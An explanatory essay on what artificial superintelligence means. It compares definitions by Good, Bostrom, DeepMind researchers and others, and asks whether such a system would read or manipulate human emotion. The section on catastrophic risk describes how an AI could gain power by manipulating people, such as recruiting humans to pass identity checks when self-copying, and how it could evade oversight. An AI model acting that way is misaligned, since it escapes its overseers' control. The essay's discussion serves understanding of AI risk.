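# Artificial superintelligence: what the term means, how it differs from general intelligence, and whether such a system would understand and manipulate human emotion

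## The terms and the three claims about emotion

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed people in virtually every kind of thinking. Philosophers have discussed the idea for decades, and it is now also a matter of company strategy and public policy. Constantin (2026) reported in late November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. The definition of superintelligence does not settle whether such a system would understand human emotion, exploit it or have emotions itself.

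### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs well in only one domain, sometimes better than any human. Deep Blue, a chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was willing to call such machines "domain-specific" superintelligences. The term can therefore cover a chess program, and the systems that worry people differ from it in performing well across many domains.

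Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. For example, it could work as a remote colleague who learns bookkeeping this month and contract law the next, about as well as an ordinary employee would. Definitions differ on which person and which tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human and most cognitive tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped guide, requires performance at or above the human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks, so a system could meet the DeepMind definition and fail this one. Joe Sutherland, who directs a centre for AI literacy, recalls in Emory University's *Q&A* (2025) that AGI used to mean something like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*,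 and that some major laboratories now apply the term to programs that match experts at specific tasks.

ASI combines the breadth of AGI with a much higher level of performance. Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability across virtually all domains of human activity, which excludes AlphaGo (superhuman at the board game Go) and AlphaFold (superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins). Their ASI would also outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts, on the scale of an entire research field or a large corporation. However, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that much of the literature uses AGI and superintelligence interchangeably.

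The AI systems most people use today are large language models. These are neural networks, made of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers first train the network to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly after each wrong prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the network to answer and to act by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and, in fields such as mathematics and coding, outputs that a program confirms are correct. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can connect them to a web browser, a memory and other software so that they carry out tasks with little supervision.

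Researchers dispute whether such a model still counts as narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts class ChatGPT as narrow, but some disagree. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) explains that the label fits badly because a system that translates, drafts contracts and writes software is narrow only if "language" is a single domain, and a domain that wide is meaningless. It proposes judging a system by how much of the adapting human engineers must do for each new use. By that measure, most current models are still narrow, though to varying degrees.

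Their achievements are harder to call narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra close together among the strongest models of November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Genewein and colleagues describe an AI that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and one that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These achievements are in mathematics and engineering, and they don't show how well the same systems handle people.

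### A salesperson and an anxious customer

The terms for handling people are easiest to learn from an ordinary example. A customer in an appliance shop wants a washing machine. She has asked twice what happens if it leaks, mentioned that her last one flooded the kitchen, and kept looking at the price tag. The salesperson earns a commission on extended warranties.

He concludes that she is anxious. This is emotion inference, which means working out what someone feels from signals (the repeated question, the glances at the price) and context (the flood).

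Theory of mind is the wider ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists test children for it with stories about false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* describes one in which Jill puts a toy in a drawer and goes away, and the toy ends up in a cupboard before she returns. Asked where Jill will look for it, younger children consistently say the cupboard, because that is where the toy is, while older children say the drawer, because Jill thinks it is there. The customer in the shop also has a false belief. She does not know that the manufacturer's guarantee already covers leaks for five years, and a salesperson who realises this can predict that she will pay for a warranty she does not need.

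Psychologists also distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling or being moved by it. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Cognitive Vs Emotional Empathy* describes the first as understanding an emotion "on an intellectual level" and the second as actually experiencing it. A person can have one without the other. For example, a practised salesperson may understand a customer's worry in detail but feel nothing, while a colleague may pick up the customer's unease without working out its cause.

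A salesman could tell a customer how rarely a machine leaks and what the guarantee covers, in which case she will probably buy it without the extra warranty. Or he could keep quiet about the guarantee, describe a neighbour's ruined floorboards, and wait. Both are persuasion, because both use communication to change what she believes or does. The story about the floorboards is also manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

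Philosophers have not agreed on a stricter definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Silence about the guarantee looks like trickery, and sighing and checking his watch until she signs would be pressure. Bypassing reason is the most intuitive of the three ideas, but it risks excluding too much. If it means what subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do, almost nothing in the shop qualifies, because the customer is still deliberating, however badly. If it means influence that the target does not notice, nagging and guilt trips don't qualify, although most people would call both manipulative. The encyclopedia's list of everyday tactics includes drawing someone's attention to something she fears and heightening the fear,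 which exactly matches the floorboards example.

The dispute matters for research on AI. Experimenters can measure persuasion by how far a conversation shifts people's opinions. To say how much of that shift was manipulation, they must also distinguish fair influence from unfair influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

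### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Suppose now that an ASI replaces the salesperson. People commonly expect that it would infer feelings better than humans do, use this ability to steer people, and have feelings of its own. People tend to hold these three expectations together. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), for instance, characterises AGI by a single list of purported attributes that includes abstract thinking, creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions.

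Treating the claims about emotion as a single claim can lead to mistakes in both directions. Someone who is sure that machines cannot feel may conclude that a machine could not recognize a customer's anxiety, and someone comforted by a chatbot may conclude that it cares. Neither conclusion follows, because a salesperson can understand a customer's worry and feel nothing.

The claim that an ASI would infer feelings better than people do is about accuracy. Researchers can test its foundations by having people and AI systems judge the same faces, voices or situations, then comparing their answers with a reliable record of what the person being judged felt. The claim may be partly true by definition, since *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) counts social skills among the things at which a superintelligence must excel. Anyone who adopts that definition still has to ask whether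 a machine that far surpasses people in science and engineering will also surpass them at inferring feelings.

The claim about steering requires more, because "would use" covers several conditions. In its discussion of how people could lose control of AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and the setting in which people deploy it. In the shop, a salesperson might be able to frighten the customer but decline to, or be willing but work at the returns desk and have no one to sell to. Persuasion experiments test only capability. To learn about propensity, researchers have to observe what a system does when manipulation would serve its goal. A system's access to people depends on decisions that developers and their customers make. The propensity can also come from people, since a shop owner can instruct an AI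 sales agent to push warranties. Companies have already begun to put AI sales agents on their websites.

To have feelings of its own, a superintelligence would need phenomenal consciousness, which means subjective experience. High scores on tests of emotional understanding cannot establish that a system has it, and neither can fluent talk of sadness, because language models learn from text in which people describe their own sadness. Establishing it would require both facts about the system's internal workings and a theory of which physical systems have experiences, and no such theory is generally accepted. Bostrom deliberately left open in his definition whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines theory of mind, deception and persuasion by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assumes nothing about consciousness.

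### Why emotion bears on catastrophic risk

Much of the concern about superintelligence is about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. One natural doubt is that software in a data centre has no body, so it could not physically stop people from switching it off.

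Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, argued that humans owe their position on Earth to their brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth, because brains made complex social organisation and technology possible. He expected a superintelligence to be extremely effective at "persuading and manipulating", among much else. The analogy is incomplete, since early humans also had hands. But a system that can communicate may not need hands if it can get people to act for it. Its operators, customers and admirers have hands, as well as passwords, bank accounts and legal authority. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls manipulation "a form of power" because the manipulator gets someone to do what that person was not initially inclined to do.

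For example, in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed identity checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete when copying themselves onto rented computers. A person who had agreed to help could pass such a check in minutes. The same report lists theory of mind and persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, along with deception and the evasion of oversight.

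The report also suggests that as people grow more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. They would be acting on the belief that the systems have feelings, and that belief can affect risk whether or not it is true.

A system without a body could gain power in ways other than influencing people. An AI that finds hundreds of software flaws might take over computers without persuading anybody, and robots may eventually let it act physically. Superhuman intelligence also doesn't guarantee superhuman influence. Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. People can also walk away from someone who is trying to persuade them.

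## The parts of a definition of superintelligence

Whether a superintelligence would be good with people depends partly on how we define the word. A definition has to specify four things: which domains count, which humans the system must beat (the comparison class), by how wide a margin, and how much time each side gets. A pocket calculator beats every living person at arithmetic, by an enormous margin and in a fraction of the time, so a definition that didn't require ability in other domains would include it.

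### Good and Bostrom

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British mathematician Good (1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition's domains are all intellectual activities, its comparison class is the cleverest person, and its margin is "far", but it does not mention time.

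Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good concluded that such a machine could design even better ones. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, liken the process to a rocket that launches another rocket. For Good, the ability to design better machines follows from the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane make self-improvement a condition. They separate "ultraintelligence" from superintelligence and reserve the older word for a system that can also improve its own architecture. Good's machine only has to be able to design a better machine, not rebuild itself.

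Good's wording is too strict if taken literally. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) interprets it as requiring a machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. Noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity, but two careful players always draw, so no machine can far surpass a careful human at it. On this reading, no machine could meet the definition.

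Bostrom's 1998 definition avoids this problem with the word "practically". He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His examples of what this covers are social skills, wisdom in general and creativity in science. No other definition in this section explicitly mentions social skills.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, gives a shorter definition, which *AI as IA* quotes as an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the examples and the comparison with "the best human brains". Read literally, it would include a system that greatly exceeds the average adult but not the best surgeon or negotiator. Bostrom probably did not mean to set the bar so low, but the sentence that later authors copy does not rule out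 this reading.

### Faster, more numerous or better

The 2014 book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces its definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

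Working faster is different from having more workers. Ten people and one person working ten times as fast both supply ten hours of work in an hour, but the ten people have to divide up the task and talk to each other, and some tasks can't be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group brings varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast system could also try several approaches in turn.

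Quality is harder to picture. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *FAQ* that a dog's brain would not be equivalent to a human's no matter how much it was sped up. He called an intellect that is merely fast "weak" superintelligence and one that is also qualitatively superior "strong", but admitted that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

The distinction between the forms matters for safety because limiting one may not limit the others. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed making AI safer by restricting its computing power and memory, but they acknowledged that a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually give rise to the others. For instance, a very fast mind could use its extra time to work out how to build a better one.

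### Ladders and levels

"Much", "far" and "greatly" are vague, so several researchers have tried to replace them with levels of performance. One scale that AI safety researchers use has five levels, which apply to one domain at a time. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human system does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system usually beats everyone and always beats most people. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal system performs as well as possible.

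On this ladder, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Including "optimal" accounts for games like noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence would play perfectly but could only draw against a careful child. The definition leaves the size of a "significant" margin undefined.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another set of grades, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the framework as grading performance from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and separately classing a system as narrow or general. A third, independent scale measures autonomy, meaning how far the system acts without a person directing it.

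The performance levels correspond to percentiles of human performance. "Competent" is roughly the median, and a system at the top level outperforms every individual. Percentiles don't measure how large the lead is, so a general system that was only slightly better than the best person at everything would reach the top level. Good and Bostrom would not have counted it as superintelligent, because their definitions require a large lead.

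*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different objection, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised in 2025. They criticised the framework for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels instead. A system at the fourth level can handle most domains of human cognitive work, and one at the fifth can handle all of them. The phrase "virtually all domains" falls between these two levels.

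### A bar set by whole organisations

Most of these definitions compare the machine with individuals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is stricter. It requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise, but does not specify whether the advantage lies in generality, quality, speed or something else.

Genewein and colleagues define ASI more specifically, as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated learning of 2010. It would also finish at least ten times faster.

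The definition specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of experts could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Experts limited to 2010 technology could not do that in ten years.

Genewein and colleagues also considered, but rejected, a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They thought this could set the bar much higher, because people working with AI might remain useful far into the superintelligent range. They also thought it encouraged the mistaken idea that people would no longer be needed, since even a system that needed no human help with its thinking would need people to steer it towards results they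 found worthwhile.

They concede that a system which performed only at expert level, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. That seems right, because nobody is an expert in everything. Such a system could give sound advice on tax law, tropical medicine and bridge design, but would still fall well short of their standard.

Nobody could run this test, because it would mean recruiting perhaps 20,000 experts, taking away every tool invented since 2010, and waiting a decade. Genewein and colleagues use the threshold to convey scale, and say they do not need a sharp definition because they treat intelligence as a continuum. That is reasonable for discussing how AI might develop beyond human level, but a regulator who had to decide whether a particular system qualified would need a different criterion.

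### A margin that can be measured

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tried to define superintelligence in a way that an auditor could check. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can harness. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5.

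The central test for level 5 concerns margin and coverage. The examiner sorts a large collection of tasks into families, such as drafting contracts or repairing software, and scores every attempt from 0 to 1. Teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, attempt the same tasks under the same limits on cost and equipment. For each family the examiner then calculates a margin:

m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

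Here q_A is the AI's average score in the family, q_H is the experts' average, s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between their scores, and n is the number of tasks. The standard error, s / √n, measures how much the average difference might vary by chance. The AI covers a family if its margin is at least 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence that the difference is real. Coverage is the share of families the AI covers, and it must be at least 0.95, or 19 out of 20.

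This formula is much more precise than "greatly exceeds", but it measures how confident the examiner can be that the AI is ahead, and is a poor measure of how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.81 in a family and the experts average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On 25 tasks the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the AI fails. On 400 tasks the standard error falls to 0.005 and the margin rises to 2, so the AI passes with the same tiny lead. Conversely, an AI with a lead of 0.2 on only five tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3, has a margin of about 1.5 and fails.

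An examiner could also require a system to beat the experts by a minimum margin, but scores cannot exceed 1. If the experts average 0.97, no system can beat them by more than 0.03, however intelligent it is. Harder tasks would allow a larger margin, provided the examiner could still tell which of two answers was better.

Chojecki states the coverage rule together with a requirement that the margin reach 2 in every family. That requirement would bring coverage to 1 and make the 0.95 threshold redundant. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the lower figure "as a reminder". The stricter rule would bring back the problem of noughts and crosses, because one family in which the experts score perfectly would disqualify every possible system.

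Level 5 has five further requirements:

- Returns on self-improvement must not be diminishing in at least 80% of families, and may diminish only slightly in the rest.
- The system must score at least 0.9 for coordination, for the accuracy of its probability estimates and, if it is a robot, for physical action.
- It must score at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it does per dollar.
- It must keep adopting new tools and revising itself in ways that demonstrably help.
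- Its overall score must be two fixed steps above the score for level 4.

Several of these concern how fast the system improves rather than what it can do now. A machine that beat every team of experts at everything but had stopped revising itself would not meet the definition. The coordination score, which Chojecki calls "sociality", measures how much better the system performs when several agents work together than when one works alone. A system could get full marks without ever dealing with a customer, so the score does not bring social skills back into the definition.

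| Definition | Domains | Comparison class | Margin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | "Far" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field, including social skills | The best human brains | "Much" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | "Greatly" | Not stated, but one of the three forms is defined by speed |
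| Five-rung ladder | Every cognitive domain | All humans | Significant, or else perfect performance | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | General, as opposed to narrow | Every individual | None beyond being ahead | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | Reliably ahead | Ten years for the experts, about one at most for the ASI |
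| Chojecki, 2025 | At least 95% of task families | Expert teams or the best automated systems | Two standard errors | The same limits for both sides |

### Three cases

AlphaFold, the protein program, is the easiest case because it covers too few domains to meet any definition in the table. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such a program a "savant" and objects that the term "narrow superintelligence" corrupts the broad definition that Good and Bostrom gave.

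The same paper includes a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that exceeds humans in 17 of 20 domains. Chojecki would require 19. Neither number follows from the phrase "virtually all", but the difference could matter a great deal for emotion, because a system allowed three exceptions could be hopeless at recognising worry, comforting the bereaved and settling quarrels, and still count as superintelligent. Such a system would fit Bostrom's 1998 definition less easily, because he names social skills among the fields that count.

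An average human mind running a thousand times faster than normal, the speed-up Bostrom used as an example in *FAQ*, would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours. The gap in hardware speed is much larger. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's estimate that neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, against two billion for a modern processor, though they caution that clock speed alone does not determine performance.

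Whether this mind is superintelligent depends almost entirely on how much time a task allows. If it and the best human lawyer each had one afternoon to master an unfamiliar field of law, it would probably win easily, because it would have the equivalent of several months to study. If both had as long as they liked, it would be an average mind with an average mind's blind spots. Bostrom called a human-like brain at accelerated speed weak superintelligence, and this mind would also meet the 2014 definition of the speed form if "a human intellect" means an ordinary one. It is less clear that it would meet his requirement that a superintelligence be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, since a thousand years of ordinary thought might or might not produce general relativity.

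The fast mind would fail the test set by Genewein and colleagues. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 years of expert thought, while the fast mind would have about a year, in which it could do a thousand years of ordinary thought. It would have an advantage only on problems whose steps must be done in order, because it could do a thousand years of thinking in sequence, while each expert could do only ten.

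In conversation, the speed-up would give the mind more than half an hour to think during a customer's two-second pause. It could review everything she had said and plan several replies. But if it did not understand why the price worried her, the extra time might only make it more confident in a wrong guess.

A company of 10,000 experts has the opposite problem because it has breadth but no unity. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence comes closer to including companies, but it requires a system to vastly outperform every current cognitive system. Existing companies are among those systems, so they cannot qualify. Genewein and colleagues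 use a company of about this size as the benchmark that a superintelligence must outperform.

According to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, such a company can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into pieces that individual people can do. But it can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people it hires, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity as Einstein did. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can intervene, but no faster than any other person could, because the company as a whole applied its intelligence months earlier, through training and procedures. Similarly, the washing-machine shop's head office could spend a year studying which warranty pitch works best, but one salesperson would still have to notice that a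 customer is anxious.

It is also unclear how much a larger number of experts raises the bar. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* informally counted major advances using four lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. The commenter blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If the commenter is right, a bar of tens of thousands of experts may be little higher than one of several hundred, but if the remaining problems are harder, the size of the group still matters.

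*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, treats coordination as a separate ability. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. To be superintelligent, an AI must also surpass the average coordination ability of any possible human workforce. A supercompetent AI that worked badly in a team would therefore not be superintelligent. The definition compares the AI with a workforce's average abilities, not its total output, so one copy of a superintelligent AI might still get less done than a large company.

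### What the definitions leave out

None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to feel anything. In 2014, Bostrom again explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. *AI as IA* quotes him as saying that consciousness might matter greatly for some questions, especially moral ones, but that his book was mainly about the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

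He also left open what a superintelligence would be made of. His 1998 definitions would include cultured brain tissue or a human brain with extra circuitry. A person with an augmented brain would presumably still feel worry and affection, so a superintelligence could have feelings, though the definitions don't require them. The word "artificial" in ASI excludes the augmented person but does not settle whether a machine could have feelings.

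The definitions do not specify a system's goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* is a partial exception, because it adds that an ASI can potentially set its own goals, but it does not say which ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines ASI as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but does not assume that it would want to. Two systems could be equally superintelligent by any of these definitions, and equally good at reading an anxious customer, yet one might sell her a warranty while the other tells her that the manufacturer's guarantee already covers leaks.

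## Can intelligence be put on one scale?

Calling a machine "far more intelligent" than a person assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, as height can. Cooking ability is harder to rank, since one cook may be better at bread and another at fish. If intelligence is more like cooking, we have to decide how much each skill counts before we can say which of two minds is more intelligent.

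### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt at a single scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess. The agent's score is:

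Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. Σ_μ means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
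- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score, the Legg-Hutter score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

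The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. They argue that a crude learning program would score higher. The program keeps a table of which actions have worked well, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of the continuum on which they place AGI and ASI.

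Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which. A computer can produce estimates that eventually reach the right answer, but there is no general way to confirm when they have reached it. Even if K were known, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or a formal definition than an algorithm.

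The score has the same problem, so it cannot serve directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern. But if we defined "random" as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

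AIXI has the best weighted average, but it isn't the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the more practical example of a car driven by AIXI, which you would not want to ride in because agents that start with knowledge of our particular world do better in it.

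### The choice of weights

Suppose there are only three tasks: a coin game, a maze, and advising the anxious customer in the washing-machine shop. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A specializes in simple games, while agent B is fairly good at everything.

| Task | Weight | Reversed weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
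| Maze | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Customer | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.6375** | **0.525** |
| **Total with reversed weights** | | | **0.3** | **0.525** |

With the original weights, A is more intelligent. With the weights reversed, B is, although neither agent has changed.

The same thing can happen to the real score, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language. On a machine with a very short built-in command for "anxious customer", the customer task would be the simplest of the three.

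Switching to a different machine changes a task's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. A change of that size is harmless for many purposes, but here each bit doubles or halves a task's weight. In the example, changing the complexity of two tasks by only two bits put B ahead.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that the effect could be almost as large as the scale allows. One of their examples puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which the first action determines whether an agent receives full reward forever or none at all. Agents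 that happen to choose correctly score above 0.999 and all others score below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

They showed that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. An AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter say we should regard these contrived machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to find a stable average over machines, based on how easily each could simulate the others, which failed because no such average exists. Requiring a short translation program to and from some trusted machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

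Intelligence can therefore be put on one scale only after someone has chosen the weights, and no choice has been proved uniquely correct. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could count only tasks of current or future human interest. That would be much closer to what people mean by superintelligence, but AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict restriction, and people would have to agree on which tasks interest them.

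### Ahead on every dimension

Some critics think looking for a scale is a mistake. The writer Kevin Kelly argued this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay that *Wired* published in April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says science offers no such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

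Psychologists have evidence for something like a single scale in people. Legg and Hutter describe Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But this is a correlation among human brains, which all have much the same design, and it does not carry over to machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but cannot do other kinds of mental test.

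A better reply to Kelly doesn't rely on a single scale. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better at the position than the post's author, because each is better at every one of those skills.

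This works in the three-task example too. Suppose agent C scores 1.0 on the coin game, 0.9 on the maze and 0.7 with the customer. C scores at least as high as A and B on every task, so it ranks above both under any weights that give every task some importance, even though the order of A and B depends on the weights. C's total is 0.8125 with the original weights and 0.7 with the reversed ones.

If "every dimension" means every possible task, the reply fails. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is ahead of another in every computable environment. Any two agents that behave differently must at some point make different choices after the same history. We can define an environment that reproduces that history, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's. The second agent does worse in that environment, so by this standard even a superintelligence would not be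 ahead of a system that does nothing.

Most of these environments only reward one arbitrary choice, and nobody cares about them. If we restrict the comparison to tasks that matter to people, one system can be ahead on all of them. We then need a list of tasks but no weights. This helps considerably, because people who disagree about whether mathematics matters more than tact can still agree that both belong on the list. But the list may be hard to write. A commenter on the Princeton post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder fairly well, and asked whether we know those of intelligence equally well.

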